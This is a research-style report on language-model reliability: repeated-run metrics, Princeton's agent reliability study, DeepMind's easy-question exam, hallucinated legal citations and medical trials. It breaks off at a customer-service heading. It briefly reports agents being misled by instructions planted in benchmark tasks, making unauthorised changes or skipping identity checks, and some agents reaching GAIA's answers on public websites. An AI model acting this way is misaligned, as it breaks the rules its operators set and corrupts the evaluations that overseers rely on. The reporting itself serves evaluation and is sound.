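# Reliability of language-model systems across many domains, and the data needed to adapt them to each

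## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software. Companies build them as general tools, so that one model can draft a letter, explain a tax form or correct a program. Critics have long argued that the models are less general in practice than they appear. On their account, each new use needs its own data and expert labour, and the models still produce false statements and occasionally cause harm however much work goes in. They conclude that the models can't be relied on to perform as well as they do at their best.

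Suppose a software company runs a general model that answers support questions, and it does well. The product's manuals are public, customers try each suggestion within minutes, and a bad one does little more than annoy them. The company then wants to sell the same system to an insurer for deciding claims. The relevant facts there are in private policy wordings and the insurer's past decisions, and a wrong refusal may go unnoticed for months or end in court. The third field is medical coding, which means turning a clinician's notes into the standard codes hospitals use for billing. The codes are public, but record-keeping habits differ from hospital to hospital, and a wrong code means a wrong bill. For each field, the company has to find examples of good work, people qualified to say what good work is, and a set of test cases, and it has to judge how many mistakes the customer will tolerate.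 The critics have a strong case if the company must start afresh every time, but a much weaker one if the second and third fields take little extra work.

A domain is a field of use with its own tasks, facts, rules and consequences of error, such as software support, insurance claims or medical coding.

### How a model is built

Domain data can enter a model at several stages, and the cost varies widely between them. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous, mixed collection. Each time it predicts wrongly, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few firms could repeat that to adapt a model to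 a single domain such as insurance claims. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but little training in using it helpfully.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers and acts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on worked examples, which in the insurer's case might be several thousand past claims with the correct decision attached. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the training program rewards success. People can grade the attempts, or software can when it can check the answer automatically, as in mathematics or code. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task with automatic grading, such as a mock claims desk with invented customers.

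A firm can also adapt a model without changing its weights. It can write instructions, include a few solved cases in the prompt, or add retrieval, which is software that finds documents relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. Domain adaptation covers everything from a page of instructions to months of further training. Two people who disagree about whether a model "needs domain data" may be thinking of different methods.

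Customers use a system rather than a model alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as opening files or issuing payments. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. A stricter definition helps, in which reliability means dependable correctness over repeated runs, under altered conditions and in real use. An average score does not capture this. For example, an insurance claims system that is right 95% of the time may get the same 5% of cases wrong on every run, in which case the insurer can learn to send them to staff. But if it gets a different 5% wrong each time, the insurer can't predict which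 cases to check.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a nonexistent reduced-fare policy for bereaved passengers. Retrieval does not rule out hallucination. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists it as an open problem even when users supply the evidence. For example, an insurer that gives a model the full policy can still get back an exclusion the policy does not contain. A harmful output is a reply or action that injures someone or breaks a safety rule. It can be accurate, as correct instructions for making a poison would be.

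### The argument in premises

In these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Uses of language models multiply, across more and more domains.
2. Good performance in a domain depends on data from that domain.
3. The cost of that data recurs with each new domain.
4. Hallucinations and harmful outputs can become rarer but never reach zero.
5. So reliable deployment lags behind capability, and goes on lagging as uses multiply.

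The argument has no single author. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, argued for premises 2 and 3 before ChatGPT existed. In Axios' *AI pioneer looks to specialize products for real-world business* (2020), he said of checking manufactured goods for defects, "Every factory and every unique product needs its own trained AI model." *How To Unlock AI Value* extends the point to hospitals, each of which codes its electronic records differently and so needs a system trained on its own data. Ng told MIT Sloan that tens of thousands of projects worth $1 million to $5 million each were not being done because nobody could hire 10,000 engineers to build 10,000 custom systems.

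Ng had specialised models in mind, many of them for images, and language models soon weakened the case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) began from the same complaint, that needing "a large dataset of labeled examples for every new task" limits the usefulness of language models. Fine-tuning at the time typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The paper proposed GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, as a solution and tested it without fine-tuning. The prompt contained only an instruction and, in the most generous condition, as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The higher score was the best then known for answering without looking anything up, even counting fine-tuned models. GPT-3 still did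 poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. Anyone who defends premise 2 today therefore has to say how much domain data a model still needs after training on much of the public web, and for which parts of the job.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports premise 4, writing that hallucinations are "absolutely core to how LLMs work" and that removing them will take new approaches based on different ideas. The economist Gary Smith makes both halves of the argument in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (Mind Matters, 2026). He argues that the models predict text without understanding it, and that the promising path is "extensive post-training by domain experts". His evidence is a small experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly labelled a drawing of a possum when he asked for five body parts, but failed when he asked for six parts or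 for a kangaroo. Smith suspected that Google's trainers had trained the model specifically on the original question, but then the original request failed too. A few informal trials with one model cannot support a general conclusion, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to tell missing training data from inconsistency.

The conclusion does not follow from premises 1 to 4 alone. A recurring cost is a serious obstacle only if it stays high, and transfer, meaning improvement in one domain from training in another, could lower it. If each new domain cost a fifth less than the one before, a hundred domains would together cost less than five times as much as the first, compared with a hundred times as much if the cost never fell. Errors that never reach zero hold back deployment only where the error rate is too high for the domain. The number of wrong decisions also depends on how much the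 system is used. If the error rate halves while the number of decisions quadruples, the number of wrong decisions doubles, even though each customer is safer than before.

### Four claims that people run together

Premise 2 could be false for training data and still be true for test data. Suppose the general model can already code medical records well. The company then needs no training data from hospitals, but it cannot know this until it has tried the model on records that qualified coders have already coded. Better general training does not remove that need, though a test set is usually much smaller than a training set. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) reports, as a lesson learned "the hard way", that domain experts must help create such a dataset from the very start, or the resulting hallucination measurements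 lack scientific validity. The test cases also have to stay out of the training data, since a model that has seen them may only be reproducing memorized answers. If premise 2 held only for testing, there would still be a recurring cost, but a smaller one than Ng had in mind.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the claim "It cannot be perfect" by arguing that hallucination is theoretically inevitable. There is also a practical reason, which ties premise 4 to premise 2. Any finite training set contains a vanishingly small share of an unbounded number of facts, and a model is likely to hallucinate where facts were missing from its training. This reasoning applies to a model that answers questions on any subject from memory. It applies less well to the insurer, whose questions concern a finite list of policies that it can give the model, though errors can still occur.

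The claim that these systems cannot be good enough is much stronger than the claim that they cannot be perfect, and does not follow from it. Aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, rather than zero (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*). What counts as good enough depends on how much harm an error does and on whether anyone reviews the work. A 2% error rate is a nuisance in support replies, but it means 2,000 wrong decisions a year for an insurer that lets the system decide 100,000 claims without review. In Mind Matters, Smith moves quickly from inconsistent answers to weaknesses that are "fatal" for many applications, without giving a figure for how much inconsistency a given application could tolerate.

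The best support for the stronger claim concerns present methods and demanding uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses evidence published before December 2025. It finds that hallucinations and many other failures have become less likely, but that no combination of methods "ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". The field is moving fast, so this finding may not hold for later methods. It also does not establish what share of useful work is critical in this sense.

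### Three views of the burden

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that the burden of adapting a model recurs with each task. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks people underrate "how much company and context specific skills are required to do most jobs". One of his examples is a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. In his view, a developer could train a model to do that, but would have to fit it to the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then start again on the next small task.

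Others expect the skills from general training to carry over to all domains. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that the company builds practice environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every possible skill. His precedent is pretraining, where a wide enough mix of text produced abilities that nobody had trained for individually. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, concede that skills from today's narrow environments "generalize poorly" but predict that training across thousands of varied ones will yield models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Both forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in them, since Amodei sells the models and Barnett and colleagues sell the environments. Learning on the job, where a deployed model retains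 what it learns from experience, would also reduce the work of adapting models to each domain. Amodei gave it a good chance of arriving within a year or two, while Patel estimated five to ten years for a human-level version.

Reliability might instead come from the system around the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring "to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures". The report is discussing misuse, but the same reasoning applies to honest mistakes, provided the layers do not all fail on the same cases. TurboTax, an American tax program, is an example. According to Smith in Mind Matters, a language model words its exchanges with the user, while the program "relies on experts for its calculations" and for deciding what to ask. This arrangement still requires domain-specific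 work, because the expertise had to be built into the tax software, much of it presumably before language models came along.

### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But reported use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, so adoption has barely begun in many domains.

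Premises 2 and 3 depend on how much data it takes to adapt a model to a domain, what that data costs, and whether general training can replace it. Premise 4 depends on why models hallucinate and whether hallucination can be stopped entirely, and separately on whether harmful outputs can be eliminated. How much the premise matters depends partly on how far hallucination rates have already fallen. The step from premise 4 to the conclusion depends on what counts as "good enough", which involves how small errors add up over long tasks, how many of them checking catches, and how much testing it would take to show that the remaining errors are tolerable. The conclusion can also be measured directly. Rabanser and colleagues hold that "reliability lags capability", a claim that can be tested against both benchmark scores and the record in particular fields of work.

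## How is reliability measured, and how do current models score?

Checking whether reliability lags behind capability requires a separate score for each. Developers usually report capability as average accuracy, the share of test tasks a model gets right in one attempt. Measuring reliability takes several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal average accuracy.

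Suppose the insurer runs two claims systems eight times on each of 100 sample claims. One, the erratic system, has a 90% chance of deciding any claim correctly on each run. The other, the lopsided system, decides 90 of the claims correctly every time and the other ten wrongly every time. Both average 90%. The erratic system's pass^8, the chance that it decides a claim correctly all eight times, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Its pass@8, the chance that it does so at least once, is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%. The lopsided system scores 90% on both measures because its decision on a claim never changes.

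These two systems are the extreme cases. For an average score of a, pass^k ranges from a^k, in the erratic system, to a, in the lopsided one. The lower limit holds because x^k is convex, so raising each task's success rate to the power k and then averaging gives at least as much as averaging the rates first and then raising the result to that power. If a system's published average is 90%, its pass^8 could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

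Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a good attempt. For example, a programmer with automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect as it stands. Systems with different pass^k scores can still make the same number of errors. If 1,000 customers file claims like those in the sample, either system will decide about 100 of them wrongly. The lopsided system is easier to manage only because its mistakes are predictable.

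### Four dimensions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeated success as only one part of reliability. The Princeton team surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and derived four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

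Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. For the main measure, outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)^2 from the success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1 on that task, four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. Zero out of five also gives 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With enough runs, the insurer's lopsided system would score 1 and its erratic system 0.64. Other consistency scores compare the actions an agent takes from run to run, their order, and how much time and money the agent uses.

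Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers measure it by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. They alter conditions by making tools fail (for instance, by timing out), changing the format of incoming data, or rewording the instruction, so that "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan".

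Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance which results to trust. It includes calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is. They then group tasks with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on 70% has a gap of 0.2 and a score of 0.8.

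A well-calibrated agent can still give no sign of where its mistakes are. If it reports 80% confidence on every claim and gets 80% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but the insurer can't tell which claims to check. A further score, discrimination, is the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence levels would score about 0.5. For the dimension as a whole, the researchers use the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

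In this study, safety covers only how often an agent breaks a rule while doing a legitimate task, and how much damage follows. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that did something severe in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, and advise treating any drop in safety as a separate reason to block deployment.

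### What the Princeton team found

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, with an agent that talks with a customer, consults a database and takes actions such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 and used pass^k to measure consistency on it. The Princeton team used only the 26 airline tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified.

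Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and altered the data formats. Where the provider allowed it, they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from things customers cannot control, such as how busy the provider's servers were.

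Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model development brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table below gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, and the trend the researchers describe.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Trend in recent models |
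|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | Little progress |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | Most models near the maximum |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | Modest improvement |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 | Clear improvement |

Even the best outcome consistency leaves considerable variation. An agent would score 0.87 if one run in five had a different result on a fifth of its tasks and every run had the same result on the rest. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Their use of time and computing also varied widely, which makes costs hard to budget. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of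 solving a task and so vary more in which one they use.

Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The agent with the highest overall reliability completed about a sixth fewer tasks after the rewording. This is a problem for companies that want to use agents with customers, because customers will phrase the same request differently.

Models improved most clearly in calibration, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and in following rules. On τ-bench, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common fault, which matters for insurers because their work consists mostly of paying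 the right amount.

An agent's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on one of two general benchmarks, but 62.8% and 0.61 on the other. Because the results differ this much, a customer cannot assume that either will hold for insurance claims.

Whether the gains in reliability are "small improvements" also depends partly on the scale. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even weak agents score high on the reliability scale. The least accurate agent scores 0.69, partly because it fails so consistently and because tool faults do not reduce its few successes. It may be fairer to compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent fails about three-quarters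 fewer tasks than the least accurate, and its shortfall in reliability is about half as large. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less.

The team corrected two problems between its preprint and the final version. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. The agents also had access to GAIA's answers, both in a file and on public websites that some of them visited. According to Princeton, the general trend held after the team fixed both problems and added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

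Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also have overstated the agents' reliability, since some models are most accurate at a higher temperature, where their behaviour varies more.

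### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their four dimensions of reliability are independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one dependable within its limits. Improving one therefore does not automatically improve the other. The opposing view is that reliability needs no separate study because it will improve as models do. A model that succeeded at every task on every attempt would have a pass^k of 100% and perfect outcome consistency.

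The consistency formula shows why greater capability might not improve reliability at first. As an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, its consistency score on that task falls from 0.36 to zero, because the outcome becomes harder to predict. The score starts to rise only when the success rate passes 50%. The dashboard results fit this pattern fairly well. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, completed 50.3% of its tasks, while the least accurate agent had a consistency score of 0.80.

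The results for the most accurate agents give the objection some support. The four most accurate, which completed between 74.6% and 80.0% of their tasks, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, so consistency may well rise if accuracy keeps rising. The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check. An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule, for example by issuing the correct refund without checking who asked for it, and no gain in task success would rule that out. How well the objection holds overall depends on how close to perfect the models get.

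### Easy questions, asked again and again

The Princeton tasks are hard enough that failures are unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released on November 24, 2026, instead tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks for the colour of the third letter in each word on a pictured neon sign. Others involve counting objects, simple arithmetic or following an instruction about format. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

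The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. On a stricter measure, which DeepMind calls family pass^4, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four of its questions correctly on all four attempts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish news summary, describes this requirement as 16 correct answers in a row.

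DeepMind sampled each question six times, according to Faisal, who does not explain how it turned six samples into a score for four attempts. The usual method is to average over all 15 ways of choosing four samples from six. If DeepMind used it, a question with one wrong answer in six would score one third, because only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer. A family's score would then be the product of its four questions' scores.

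OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% in single attempts and 92.4% on the family measure. If its errors had been spread evenly across all the questions, its family score would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. The actual score is much higher, so the errors must cluster. Astra lost credit equivalent to about ten of the 136 families and was close to flawless on the rest, which makes it more like the insurer's lopsided system than the erratic one. All five leading models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they are able to solve them all but do not do so consistently.

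Models differ much more on the strict measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues found that even weak models could solve nearly every family at least once, so it is hard to tell the best model from the worst by pass@4 alone.

Most of the remaining errors involve images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. Of the exam's 544 questions, 316 include an image, but even allowing for that, a question with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as a question in text alone. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far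 less with images than with text and symbols. These results matter more to an insurer that wants a model to assess photographs of damaged cars than to one that wants it to read letters.

The way DeepMind chose the questions limits what can be inferred from the scores about ordinary use. The researchers started with failures that people had shared on social media and used them to decide which abilities to test. They then wrote new seed questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore leaves out the easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which may be the great majority. A model that fails 8% of the families probably fails a smaller share of everyday requests, but the exam can't be used to estimate that share.

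The filter may have affected the ranking too. The screening panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all older than the leaders in the final results. A question that exposed a weakness specific to Gemini or Claude models therefore had more chances to be included than one that exposed a weakness specific to OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues do not attribute Astra's lead to this, and Astra may simply be the best of the 18, but small differences between companies are a weak basis for a buyer's choice.

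People also make mistakes on these questions. DeepMind kept a seed question only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' single-attempt scores. A person who made random mistakes at that rate would answer all four questions in a family correctly only about 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The raters' mistakes probably clustered too, so the true figure would be higher. Although the exam does not show that models are less reliable than people on simple questions, it shows that they fail on some questions that nobody would expect them to fail on, which makes it harder for users to know when to check.

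### The newest models

The Princeton study and the DeepMind exam both show that a good average can hide a lot of inconsistency. The Princeton study cannot be used to check the exam's results for the newest models, because the most recent models it tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The exam covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, but it consists of single questions and gives the models no tools. The gap of 7.6 points between what Astra can do and what it does every time is evidence that inconsistency persists in late 2026. Because the exam provides results for only one date, it does not show whether the gap is growing or closing.

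The studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models are more dependable, in large part because they use different measures. Princeton found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, whereas the leading models on DeepMind's exam are far ahead of the weakest. A weak model that fails the same task every time can score well on Princeton's outcome consistency and badly on DeepMind's family pass^4, which gives credit only for success.

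ShellBench, a benchmark from the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners, provides some evidence on newer models working as agents. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 100 tasks, such as reconciling expenses and answering long email threads, which the developers modelled on records of real use. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of them, and 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. Some tasks contain malicious instructions planted to mislead the agent. Princeton left deliberate attacks out of its study, so the two sets of safety results are not comparable. The 62.5% completion rate is also an average, so the chance of completing a task four times out of four could be anywhere from 15% to 62.5%, depending on whether the agent fails the same tasks each time.

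## How reliable are these systems in particular fields of work?

Benchmarks score an agent's work without anyone correcting it first. In a real job, a lawyer may look up a citation, a doctor may overrule a suggestion and a programmer may run the tests, so the finished work can contain far fewer errors than the model's output. If nobody checks, it can contain nearly as many. Language models have been used for several years and tested in controlled studies in law, medicine, customer service and software. These fields differ considerably in who is there to catch a mistake.

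### Legal research tools

Lawyers need to cite exact cases, and a case invented by a model can look just like a real one. Companies that sell legal databases tried to solve this with retrieval, which gives the model real judgments to answer from, and some advertised their products as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested this claim in the first preregistered study of such tools, meaning that the researchers committed to their methods before collecting results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

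Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* counts an answer as a hallucination if it gets the law wrong or cites a source that does not support it, so the figures cover much more than invented cases. One answer relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In the journal version (2025), Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. A tool can keep its hallucination rate down by leaving questions unanswered, so a buyer needs to know both its hallucination rate and how often it is right.

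Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 33% of its answers, compared with 17% for Lexis+ AI, partly because its answers were longer. According to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), they averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave Westlaw's tool more chances to include a false statement. By a rough calculation, if Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same risk per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination. Length would then explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools.

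These results are old and the products have since changed, so beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* advises reading the study "with caution in 2026". In a newer test, the benchmarking company Vals AI (2025) compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers doing research by hand. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of one another. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the 200-question test didn't include the market leaders. The test therefore can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved.

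The result bears on premise 2, that good performance depends on data from the domain. ChatGPT, a general product, kept pace with three products built for lawyers, at least on US research questions. It had an advantage on the 14 questions that involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on those questions averaged 14 points lower than on the others, and only ChatGPT's did not drop. With so few questions, though, 14 points equals two answers.

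Error rates can differ more within law than between products. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) looked at every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays. The models included OpenAI's o3, from 2025. They hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents, or misquoted them in a way that contradicted the original, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. A firm that tested such models only on statutes could badly misjudge how they handle case law.

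*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which newer models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers in a lawsuit against an airline filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000. The case is one of the earliest entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few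 where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The list has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. By November 23, 2026, the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which has reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

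The legal data company Vaquill AI analysed the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Most of the American cases, 885, involved people representing themselves. Lawyers accounted for 587, and only 116 of those were marked as having led to a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of disciplined lawyers. Still, cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

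Research products made for lawyers also appear in the list. Vaquill AI describes *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." For most of the American lawyers' cases, nobody recorded which tool was responsible, so the database can't be used to rank products.

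None of these counts is an error rate. A case reaches the database only after a series of events, and the expected number of entries is roughly the product of:

- the number of filings that people prepare with AI
- the share in which the AI introduces false material
- the share of those in which the person filing fails to notice
- the share of those that a court notices and writes about
- the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds

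A rise in the total could come from any of the five, so the database can grow faster even while each filing becomes less likely to contain a false citation. Courts recorded 1,273 cases in the first three quarters of 2026. Nobody knows how many documents prepared with AI people filed in that time, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The recorded cases would be about one in 800 filings if there were a million, and about one in 8,000 if there were ten million. Charlotin, who started the list to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

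Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Use of AI was probably still growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If so, the risk per filing may have dropped faster than the number of cases.

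But cases take time to reach the database. The November figures imply that roughly 1,630 of the listed decisions date from before May 17, 2026, though Charlotin had listed only 1,455 by that day. The missing decisions, about a tenth of the total, were presumably mostly recent, so the 14% fall from the second quarter to the third could shrink considerably as late entries come in. The fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, a larger drop, but late entries will change that figure most.

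### Medicine

In medicine, controlled trials show how much a good model's performance depends on the person using it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases, half with GPT-4 and their usual references and half with only the references. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only references.

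Members of the public who consulted language models identified medical conditions far less often than the models did alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical situation and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group that used its usual methods, such as a search engine. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion.

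Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, raising a model's score when working alone from 95% to 99% would do little for the people in the second trial, because most of the accuracy was lost in their conversations with the model. A hospital or insurer that judges a medical chatbot by its exam results will miss these failures.

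A Kenyan trial had better results with a different arrangement, in which an OpenAI model reviewed the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert when it detected a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Independent doctors later reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

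Because clinicians stayed in charge and could ignore a poor alert, the model didn't need to be right every time, but it did need to catch more mistakes than it caused. The trial gives weaker evidence that patients benefited, since their own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI also took part in the study of its own model. Penda did not have to train a new model for this domain, but it adapted the tool's instructions to Kenyan practice and had to coach staff to respond to the alerts.

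### Customer service

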